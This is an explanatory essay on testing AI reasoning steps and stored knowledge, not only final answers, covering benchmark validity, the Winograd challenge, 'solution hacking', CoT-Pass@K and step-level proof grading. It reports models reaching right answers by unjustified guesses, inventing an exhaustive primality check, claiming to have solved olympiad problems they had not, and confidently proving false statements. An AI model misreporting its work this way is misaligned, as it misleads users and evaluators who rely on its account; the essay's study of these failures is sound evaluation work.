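# Testing the Reasoning Steps and Stored Knowledge of AI Systems, Not Only Their Final Answers

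## What a final answer leaves untested

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems, especially language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Usually, a script sends each question to the model, extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with an answer key. The model's *final-answer accuracy* is the share of questions on which the two match. It does not depend on anything the model wrote before the final answer.

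In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching, where a response gets credit only if it is identical to the answer key, contributed to the score in 81.3% of them and was the only method in 40.7%. Language models graded responses in 17.1% and human raters in 13.0%, mostly alongside another method.

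Scoring final answers by exact match costs almost nothing, and two laboratories that score the same responses get the same result. But that result can support less than people conclude from it. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that stand in for some ability, and they use the term *construct validity* for how well a score supports claims about that ability. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its metric is exact match on the last number, which leaves the reasoning steps unchecked. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence that their benchmark measured what its makers wanted to measure.

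### One question, several ways to "no"

Take the question "Could Abraham Lincoln have ridden in a powered aeroplane?" The answer is no, and it rests on two facts. Lincoln died on April 15, 1865, according to the National Park Service's *Room Where Lincoln Died*. The first powered, heavier-than-air machine to make a controlled, sustained flight with a pilot aboard was the Wright brothers' Flyer, on December 17, 1903, according to the National Air and Space Museum's *1903 Wright Flyer*. Neither fact answers the question alone. A rule has to join them: a person can ride in a kind of machine only if one exists during that person's lifetime. (The word "aeroplane" matters. A steam-powered airship flew in France in 1852, when Lincoln was 43, so the same question about a powered "aircraft" would need different facts and might well get a different answer.)

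In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected 2,780 yes/no questions whose wording does not indicate the steps needed to answer them. Crowd workers wrote out the steps for each question. Some steps are facts to look up, such as when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented. Others are operations on those facts, such as comparing the two dates.

Three models could all answer "no" to the Lincoln question in different ways. The first gives 1865 and 1903, applies the rule and concludes correctly. The second says Lincoln died in 1885, which is twenty years too late but still before 1903, so it also concludes "no". Its date could have been almost thirty-eight years too late without affecting the mark. The third model guesses. A random guess would be right half the time, and a model could do much better if it has learned that questions about long-dead people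 and modern machines tend to have the answer "no". Relying on such a pattern is a *shortcut*, a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning or knowledge the question was meant to test. Geva and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by balancing the "yes" and "no" answers and removing any question that at least four of five existing models got right. Those measures make guessing less successful across the whole set, but they can't show whether a particular "no" was a guess.

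A wrong answer also does not show whether the model's facts or its reasoning failed. A model that puts Lincoln's death in 1910 and answers "yes" has reasoned correctly from a wrong date, while a model that has both dates right and still answers "yes" has reasoned incorrectly, yet both score zero. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) criticizes outcome-only scoring in general because the score cannot show where a wrong answer began or whether a right one relied on unsupported steps. Repairing the model requires this information, because a wrong date and a faulty inference need different fixes.

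### Four things a test can examine

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the *reasoning trace*, before they give a final answer. A *step* is one inference or claim in the trace, small enough for a grader to judge right or wrong by itself. A tester who has the trace can check the steps as well as the answer.

One property to check is *validity*, meaning whether a step follows from the question or from earlier steps. The comparison of 1885 with 1903 is valid even though the first date is false. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for traces whose steps are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another. The narrower sense is more useful for a question like the one about Lincoln because it separates errors of fact from errors of inference.

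A model's *stored knowledge* consists of the facts it can use without looking them up, because training has left them in its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The trace does not reliably show which facts a model has stored. A model may know the right death date and never write it down, or may write "1865" by luck. Testers can check more directly by asking separately when Lincoln died. Similarly, Bean and colleagues recommend that when a benchmark needs background knowledge but does not aim to measure it, testers check that knowledge first and adjust the scores. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that knowledge can also pass for reasoning, when a model recalls a conclusion that the test's designers expected it to derive.

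A final answer also leaves *faithfulness* untested, meaning whether the model relied on the written steps to reach its answer. A model could settle on "no" at once and then write a paragraph about 1865 and 1903 in which every line is true and valid but none explains the answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. If someone changes 1865 to 1910 in the trace and the model still answers "no", the answer probably didn't depend on that date.

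The Lincoln question can separate all of these:

| How the model reached "no" | Answer | Steps valid? | Facts right? | Did the written steps produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died 1865, first flight 1903, so no | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Died 1885, first flight 1903, so no | Right | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lived in Illinois, first flight in North Carolina, so no | Right | No | Yes | Yes |
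| Guessed, wrote no steps | Right | None to check | Unknown | None to check |
| Settled on "no", then wrote the 1865 argument | Right | Yes | Yes | No |

Final-answer accuracy doesn't distinguish a correct answer reached through sound steps from one reached through faulty steps. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes how Nouha Dziri's team at the Allen Institute for AI checked each sub-step of long multiplications by GPT-4 and older models. The team sometimes found that wrong calculations had ended in a correct product.

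A model can also give a right answer by repeating one from its training data. This can happen through *contamination*, the presence of test questions, or close copies, in that data. Nwadike and colleagues add a milder form, in which the training data include a benchmark's practice examples but none of its test items. A model trained on ten thousand similar problems may solve the next one through familiarity. They also note that some questions require no reasoning steps. One item in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer, "appeal to ignorance," has to be recalled because it can't be worked out.

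It is hard to tell from a score alone how much of it depends on familiarity with the problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes one way to investigate this. The experiment added an irrelevant detail to problems from a graduate economics exam and left the rest of each problem, its correct answer and its worked solution unchanged. Accuracy fell by about twelve percentage points, which is evidence that success depended partly on the wording. The drop is weaker evidence of contamination, because an irrelevant detail can also mislead a solver who has never seen the problem.

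### The 2025 proposal

*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (September 2025), by Chaudhri, Baru and 30 co-authors, argues that benchmarks should test both an AI system's output and "the reasoning steps and individual pieces of knowledge" behind it. The authors concede that such test sets may be expensive to produce from scratch. They suggest generating tests from existing resources and name one, Cyc, a database of commonsense knowledge under construction since 1984. The paper was written after a workshop of more than 50 researchers at AAAI, a large annual AI conference. Most of it is about a shared, openly licensed body of knowledge that people can inspect and AI systems can use, and it discusses testing in only a few sentences near the end.

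Chaudhri and colleagues give no scoring method, sample test or cost estimate. They also complain that Cyc's owners restrict access to it and that the open version contains only a small fraction of the whole, which is a problem for a plan that relies on Cyc. The proposal is best read as a research direction from people who build knowledge bases and would like them to be used more.

Chaudhri and colleagues call the problem *proxy failure*, meaning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Exams for people are imperfect proxies too, but they argue that the gap between test and ability is much wider for machines. They give the example of a program that does well on the bar exam but is hardly fit to practise law. Competition worsens the problem because developers whose products' success depends on a benchmark have a reason to train for it.

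The gap between a test score and ability can be wider for machines than for people. An exam for lawyers can sample a small part of the job because people who can do that part can usually do much of the rest, a pattern that comes from how people learn. Nothing guarantees the same pattern in a program. Step-level tests don't fully escape this problem, since developers can train for those scores too. But they can catch some flaws that a final-answer score misses, such as a lucky guess or a wrong date that didn't affect the answer.

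### A test that fell without settling anything

Chaudhri and colleagues cite the Winograd schema challenge as their historical case. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He took the idea from a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't show which group is meant, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of councils, protests and permits.

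Each Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes the answer. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a system that ignores the key word, for example by always picking the nearest noun, gets half right on average. People score around 95%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that at the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model built by Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, had predicted in 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve the challenge.

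*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models had acquired common sense by deleting the words that made the questions answerable. RoBERTa, a language model, scored 89.7% on the original sentences. The researchers then cut sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" to "because it is too large", and the model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. It got 64.9% right. When they removed only the two nouns, it got 60.7%. Chance is 50%, so the remaining words contained clues to some of the answers. A related weakness appears in a sentence about a tree that crashes through a roof, after which the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, and a program can pick "roof" on that basis alone.

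Such leaks explain part of the 89.7% but leave much of it unexplained. Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which cut RoBERTa's score to 79.4%, against a chance level of 25%. Under this stricter rule, models that had not been trained on Winograd-style questions did no better than chance. They concluded that most of the apparent progress came from that training. Contamination may also have helped. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, cite a count that found 58.2% of the challenge's items in RedPajama, a public collection of training text.

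All of these models are old, and their failures are a poor guide to what a 2026 system knows. The lasting lesson is that passing the challenge did not establish whether a program had common sense, which the challenge was designed to find out. Chaudhri and colleagues conclude only that programs passed without the *explicit* common sense it was meant to detect. The programs may have had some implicit version, but the scores could not show whether they did.

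In 2013 the researcher Charles Ortiz and others suggested that the challenge should require systems to explain their choice of noun, to guard against this outcome. The organisers decided against it because they saw no clear way to grade the explanations. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of those organisers, later wrote that the omission may have hastened the challenge's defeat. They added that if they had required explanations, they would probably have written instead about how hard the explanations were to evaluate.

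## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Explanations are easier to grade in mathematics and the physical sciences than in the Winograd challenge, since an expert can usually tell whether a written solution establishes its answer. In 2025 and 2026, experts and model judges (language models that grade other models' work) checked thousands of solutions this way. In many, the answer was right but the reasoning did not support it.

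### How a wrong route earns the mark

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a solution that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, gave to a competition problem. The problem says that ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1, and asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|. The solution assumes, without giving a reason, that the expression equals 1 at x = 0, −1 at x = ½ and 1 at x = 1. Those assumptions lead to a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, whose absolute values add up to 17. The solution then checks that 8x² − 8x + 1 stays within bounds and concludes that 17 is the maximum. This answer is correct, but the solution shows only that 17 is possible and does not prove that larger values are impossible.

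The missing argument is short. If f(x) is the expression, then a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½). Since every value of f lies between −1 and 1, |a| is at most 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Also, b = 4f(½) − 3f(0) − f(1), so |b| is at most 8, and c = f(0), so |c| is at most 1. Therefore |a| + |b| + |c| can't exceed 17. A script that compares only final answers gives a solution the same mark whether or not it includes this argument.

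Guessing and checking is one way to reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, and *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes others. A model may search part of a range and stop at the first number that fits, without showing that no other number would. It may also extend a pattern, as one model did when asked for a formula for a sequence. It listed 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and a few more terms, guessed that they were the whole-number parts of multiples of a number near 1.6, and chose the golden ratio because it fitted.

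A model may also recall a formula that it should derive. In one physics problem, the model was supposed to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length from the law of elasticity. It got stuck on the tension, wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola ("I've seen this"), and added two lines of justification. A model may instead drop a condition without saying so and solve the easier problem that remains.

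Plain mistakes can also leave the final answer correct. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the answer depended on the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model put the sum at about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way, so the answer was right. The same model misread a tower of twenty-four 24s, each the exponent of the one below, as a tower of four, which happens to end in the same digit. Two mistakes can also cancel each other, which is one way a long multiplication with wrong sub-steps can end in the correct product.

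### What counts as a shortcut

Ren and colleagues at Alibaba call their subject *solution hacking*. They assume that each problem is meant to test certain reasoning, and that there is a set of methods experts would accept for doing it. This set can include methods other than the one in the official solution. A solution is a hack if its final answer is right but it replaces the reasoning at an essential step with a shortcut from outside the set.

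They apply the definition through three tests:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is there to test? Guessing some incidental value along the way doesn't count.
- Does it replace the reasoning, or is it another legitimate way of doing it?
- Does the solution establish the answer independently, or does it show only that a candidate is compatible with some of the conditions?

Whether a technique is acceptable depends on how the solution uses it. Trying out candidate roots of an equation is fine if the search covers every possibility. Citing a known theorem is fine, but asserting the formula that the problem asks for is not. Ren and colleagues give two chemistry solutions that both try out compounds. In the acceptable one, the model first derives an equation linking the masses of the metal and the rest of the salt, then tries iron, checks all the conditions and uses the equation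 to exclude other candidates. In the other, the model has to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It proposes thallium sulphate, finds that the percentage matches, and stops without calculating the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). It used the given percentage only to confirm a guess, when it should have used it to work out the salt.

Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example is less convincing. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues say this fails all three tests, because the model used a local search instead of number theory and verified only that its candidate matched the given number.

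But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so any six primes that multiply to the given number must be the right six, and checking their product proves the answer. The remaining objection is that the model did not use the method the problem-setter had in mind, which is a different fault from leaving an answer unsupported. The definition covers both faults, so the figures below include both. Searches of this kind seem to be a minority. Among the mathematics solutions that the study's judge flagged, numerical search accounts for 9% and enumeration for 7%, against 44% for guessed formulas and 25% for guessed answers. In physics 66% were guessed formulas, and in chemistry 60% were guessed answers.

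### How often models take them

As a first step toward measuring how common shortcuts are, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics and chemistry label 300 solutions to hard problems in those subjects. The solutions were written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview. The experts worked blind, and one expert labelled each solution. They labelled 35.2% of the solutions as shortcuts (45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics). These figures don't estimate how common shortcuts are in general, because the researchers deliberately over-represented solutions that an automatic screen had flagged.

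The labels were for building and testing a judge that could cover far more solutions. The same three models serve as the judge, voting on whether a solution is a shortcut without seeing the reference answer. The judge agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, compared with about 65% for a judge that labeled every solution honest. It identified 63 of the 103 solutions that experts had called shortcuts, a recall of 61%, and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 honest ones. Recall was highest in mathematics (76%) and lowest in chemistry (44%), where spotting a shortcut often requires working out the rival compounds independently.

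The judge missed some shortcuts because they looked like careful work. One solution contained the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

The researchers then ran the judge on eleven models' 3,528 solutions to contest problems and to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects. For comparison, they added 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems, 28.3% to the contest problems and 37.4% to *Humanity's Last Exam*. These rates include shortcuts that ended in wrong answers. They also somewhat exaggerate the effect of difficulty, because only leading models did the easy problems, while all eleven, including weak ones, did the harder ones. With only the strongest version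 from each model family, the rates still rise steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

How often models take shortcuts depends on more than difficulty. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is among the hardest in the study, yet models took shortcuts on only 16% of its problems, compared with 42% for the mathematics in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Ren and colleagues suggest that the form of the answer matters, because a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a long formula. They present this as a pattern, not an established cause.

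The reported rates are probably too low on average, but for a single model with a low rate, the error could go either way. The researchers call all their rates lower bounds because the judge missed more shortcuts (40) than it wrongly flagged (32). With the error rates from the expert sample, however, the judge would overcount wherever the true share of shortcuts was below about 30%, because false alarms on solutions without shortcuts would outnumber the shortcuts it missed. False alarms may be rarer on ordinary solutions than in a sample with many suspicious ones, since the judge flagged hardly anything on the easy problems. And when the researchers used the expert labels to correct the rates from an earlier version of the judge, the estimates for the three strongest models rose in every subject, in physics from about 13% to about 22%.

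### Taking shortcuts out of the score

Ren and colleagues propose a score that leaves shortcuts out, *derivation-adjusted accuracy*:

DAA = E[C(1 − H)]

For each problem, C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong, and H is 1 if the judge flags the solution as a shortcut and 0 otherwise. The product C(1 − H) is 1 only when the answer is right and the judge has not flagged the solution. E stands for the average over all problems.

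Claude Opus 4.7 had a final-answer accuracy of 42.0%, or 420 right answers in every 1,000. The judge flagged 21.2% of the right answers, about 89 of the 420. That leaves 331, so its derivation-adjusted accuracy is 33.1%. Across the eleven models, the flagged share of right answers ran from 8.2% to 44.1%. Six of the eleven show the range:

| Model | Final-answer accuracy (%) | Right answers flagged (%) | Derivation-adjusted accuracy (%) |
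|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 leads on final answers, but Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leads once the flagged answers are removed. Gemini's 8.2% needs a caveat because the three judges, Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did not judge their own solutions. A flag on a judge's solution counted only if both other judges agreed, while a flag on any other model's solution needed two votes out of three. This rule makes flags rarer for the three judges than they would otherwise be.

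Checking steps for errors would give a different score, because a numerical search can contain no errors and still skip the analysis the problem is meant to test. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with correct answers, it passed 14.7% of the shortcuts and flagged 53.0% of the genuine solutions, mostly for small errors.

They also tried forbidding shortcuts. If the models could have derived the answers they had guessed, banning shortcuts should make them derive more. The three judge models made 1,008 attempts at hard problems with ordinary instructions, and again with four sets of instructions against shortcuts. All four sets let the model say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The strictest set told the model to name its method in advance, avoid a list of shortcuts and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

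Under the strictest instructions, flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and final-answer accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Derivation-adjusted accuracy also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models mostly couldn't derive the answers to these problems. This seems right, but the strict wording also cost the models some solutions that the judge would have accepted, which accounted for 3.4 of the 8.2 points of lost accuracy. A milder version, which allowed a search if it was the intended method and covered every case, cut flagged solutions to 12.6% and left derivation-adjusted accuracy at 35.1%.

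Banning shortcuts sometimes improved results on contest problems, which are easier than those in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In mathematics, telling models to prove that the answer was the only possible one raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. So the models had taken shortcuts on some problems even though they could derive the answer when told to.

### Whether a working shortcut is a skill

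Engineers find roots numerically, and chemists try likely compounds before unlikely ones. A critic could reasonably argue that getting right answers by such methods is a skill, and that a benchmark should not deduct points for it.

Some of Ren and colleagues' results support the critic. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.7 imply that its solutions flagged for shortcuts were right about 43% of the time and its unflagged ones about 42%, so the shortcuts made little difference to someone who only wants answers. They mattered more with a weaker model, GPT-4.1, whose flagged solutions were right 7% of the time and its unflagged ones about 14%.

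The objection is strongest where the check is conclusive, as it is for the six primes, because the model has found the answer and shown that it is right in a way anyone can confirm. The objection is much weaker for the thallium salt or the elastic rope, where a wrong guess could have come with the same sort of justification. A user with a new problem does not have a benchmark's answer key to separate the good guesses from the bad ones. If more than half of the answers are wrong, the user needs some other way to tell which, such as a derivation that can be checked line by line.

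A model that guesses the right answer may still be unable to justify it. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by giving four models the correct answer in advance. On sets of questions that included reading comprehension as well as arithmetic, the written reasoning did not reliably improve. It got better for all four models on only one set, CosmosQA. The scores came from automatic metrics, so this is light evidence, but it suggests that having the answer and being able to justify it are separate abilities.

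Whether to deduct answers reached by shortcuts therefore depends on what the score is for. Final-answer accuracy is a fair measure of how often a model gets questions of this kind right, as long as future questions are equally easy to guess and check. Derivation-adjusted accuracy is a better measure of whether the model can reason through graduate-level physics, though it also excludes some answers that the model properly established by an unexpected method. It makes no sense for questions that test recall, and Ren and colleagues advise against using it there.

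### More attempts, more lucky answers

Lucky answers matter more when a model gets many attempts at each problem. A common measure, pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right final answer. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have about a 64% chance of including the right answer.

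Wang and colleagues had people read model solutions with right final answers and mark those with a gap in the reasoning, a logical error, a miscalculation or a misunderstood concept. They call these *false positives*. The models produced up to 256 attempts at a problem, and a scoring model picked the best. More attempts generally raised accuracy under both automatic and human marking, but the gap between the two accuracy figures did not close. It was widest for pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, without having to select one.

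*CoT-Pass@K* tries to repair the measure. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT, their name for the reasoning trace) are correct. Suppose a model makes G attempts, C of them have the right answer, and D of those also have correct reasoning. Then, writing "G choose K" for the number of ways to pick K attempts out of G:

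pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

With ten attempts, four right answers and one sound solution, pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. CoT-Pass@3 is 1 − 84/120, or 30%.

Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K to revisit a dispute about training. Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and attempts with right final answers are made more likely. Other researchers had found that, given enough attempts, the original model caught up with the trained one on pass@K, and had concluded that the training added no new ability. Wen and colleagues saw the same result when they compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained in this way. Under CoT-Pass@K, though, the trained version stayed ahead on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024, because the original model had been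 catching up partly through right answers with bad reasoning.

The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which has many physics problems. The result also depends on a small model judge with 8 billion parameters. Its errors accumulate as lucky guesses do, because one bad solution approved by mistake among 1,024 attempts is enough for a problem to count as solved. The researchers ran the judge several times on each solution and compared lenient and strict ways of combining the verdicts, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

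Their theory of why the training works is that if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, rewarding right answers will on average make sound reasoning more common. But when both reach the right answer, both get the same reward. In their training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

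Wang and colleagues saw signs that training only on final answers does harm. A small model trained this way had a false-positive rate of 25.9% on AIME problems, against 16.0% for a related model trained differently. But the test had only 90 problems, and these rates reflect seven bad solutions among 27 right answers and four among 25, which is too few to show much. A later type of model, which reasons at length before it answers, had only two false positives among 69 right answers. That count is uncertain because many of its final write-ups left out too much detail for the readers to verify the steps.

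### Newer models and graded proofs

Newer models mostly take fewer shortcuts than older ones, although the opposite might be expected if final-answer training rewards lucky guesses. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions within three model families on the same problems, using one outside judge for each family. The share of flagged solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8, which was also less accurate. The percentages aren't comparable between families because the judges differ considerably in strictness.

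The decline may only mean that newer models write more convincing prose, since the judge tends to pass text that looks like a derivation, as it did with the invented primality check. Human grading of proofs is a better guide, and it shows a large improvement over the past two years.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs of six problems worth seven points each (*Proof or Bluff?*, March 2025). The best of the eleven models they eventually tested averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven got 2 points or fewer. Models of that period did about as well as top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number. In many of the failed proofs, the models checked a pattern on small cases and declared it true in general, a method that often gives the right answer when only a number is graded. The models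 almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

Those problems were different from the ones on which the models had scored highly, so part of the shortfall may only mean that they were harder. Two other studies from 2025 compared answers and reasoning on the same problems. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced IneqMath, a benchmark on which model judges check the steps as well as the answer. Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of the final answers right, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed the check on the steps. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%.

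*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap than IneqMath did. On problems from a final-answer benchmark, requiring a correct proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. The 13 judges were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or had reached the last rounds of selection for it. They had guidelines on which omissions to forgive, and two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. Different problems, models and standards of rigour could all have contributed to the difference from IneqMath, so neither result shows how large the gap is in general.

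By spring 2026, the gap between reaching correct answers and reasoning correctly had nearly closed for the best models in contest mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where AI models graded the solutions and people then reviewed every one. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI, scored 95.2%. Other companies' models were far behind on these proofs, although their scores on final-answer contests were much closer. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.3%, 85.8% and 78.3% on final-answer contests, a spread of 14 points, but 98.2%, 74.4% and 47.0% on the olympiad proofs, a spread of 51 points.

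*Beyond Benchmarks* also includes a test in which no answer can be right by luck. The researchers took results from recent mathematics papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. Any proof of a false statement contains a bad step, so a model passes only by rejecting the statement or admitting that it can't prove it. The pass rates were 71.7% for GPT-5.5, 37.7% for GPT-5.4, and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model can thus write excellent proofs of true statements, as GPT-5.4 did at the olympiad, and still usually produce a bad proof when the statement is false.

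On the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the strongest models again did well, while results among the others were uneven. In tests described in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), a proof earned seven points if it was complete and none if any essential step was missing. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems under this rule, while none of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs with agent software. Official graders gave the proofs of another system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal threshold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system's own model judges had also credited its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, for which the official graders awarded one point each.

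## Scoring each step of a written solution

Scoring each step of a solution shows where it goes wrong, whereas a single mark, such as one point out of seven for an olympiad proof, shows only that something is wrong. Whether the judge is a person, a model or a proof checker, the procedure is to split the trace into steps, identify what each step depends on, judge each step, and then combine the judgements into a score. Choices at each stage can change the score considerably.

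### Splitting the trace and linking the steps

The simplest way to get steps is to ask the model for them. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) told models to think freely, then write a numbered list of reasoning steps, then give the answer. Their judge scored the list.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's free-form thinking into steps. It usually treats a sentence as one step, but splits it if its parts do different jobs. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes a calculation and a plan. The scheme has eight kinds of step, including reasoning, recalled facts, assumptions, plans, and reflections such as "This seems off". A plan to double-check can't be right or wrong the way a calculation can, so a scorer has to decide which kinds of step to score. On mathematics and science problems, Lee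 and colleagues judged only the reasoning steps.

The score also depends on how the grader divides the solution into steps. A solution with four correct calculations and one wrong one scores 80% if each calculation counts as one step. If the grader splits each correct calculation into setting up an equation and solving it, the same solution scores eight out of nine, or 89%.

The next task is to link each step to the earlier steps it uses. In the traces that Lee and colleagues studied, a step had on average between 1.3 and 2.0 such links, so most steps depend on very few earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) describe two advantages of these links in their survey of the field, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. A judge that reads only a step's premises has less text to process and can be more accurate because the irrelevant text is gone. The links also separate a *direct error*,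 which is a bad inference from sound premises, from an *accumulated error*, which is a sound inference from a bad premise.

Graders differ on whether a step is valid if it follows correctly from an earlier mistake. A grading prompt that Ling and colleagues used includes a worked example, "What is 15% of 80?" The first step converts 15% to 0.15, the second multiplies 0.15 by 80 and gets 120 instead of 12, and the third concludes that the answer is 120. The prompt instructs the judge to mark both the second and third steps invalid, so the score is one in three. Under this rule, one early mistake can make every later step count as an error. If a step only has to follow from the previous ones, the third step is valid and the score is two in three. Either rule is defensible, but a benchmark's designers have to state which one they use.

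### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers were grading steps by inconsistent criteria, and they proposed four that apply across subjects. The question about whether Lincoln could have ridden in a powered aeroplane can illustrate all of them:

| Criterion | What the judge asks | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Do the question, a reliable source or known facts support it? | "Lincoln died in 1885." |
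| Validity | Is it free of logical and arithmetical errors? | "He died in 1865 and the first flight was in 1903, so he could have flown." |
| Coherence | Have earlier steps supplied what it needs? | "1903 is too late, so no," when no earlier step has mentioned 1903. |
| Utility | Does it help to reach the right answer? | "Lincoln lived in Illinois." |

A step can fail on more than one criterion. Factuality covers agreement with both the material in the question and background knowledge, and checking against background knowledge usually requires a source. Coherence is the most subjective criterion because people disagree about how much a writer may leave out. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, one group of annotators marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, and another marked it as unnecessary.

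Utility has two common meanings. One is progress along a known solution. In the Game of 24, for example, a player has to make 24 from four numbers. One solution for 4, 5, 6 and 7 is 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24, so the step 5 + 7 = 12 has utility. The other meaning is the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point, which testers estimate by having a model continue from there many times and counting how often it succeeds.

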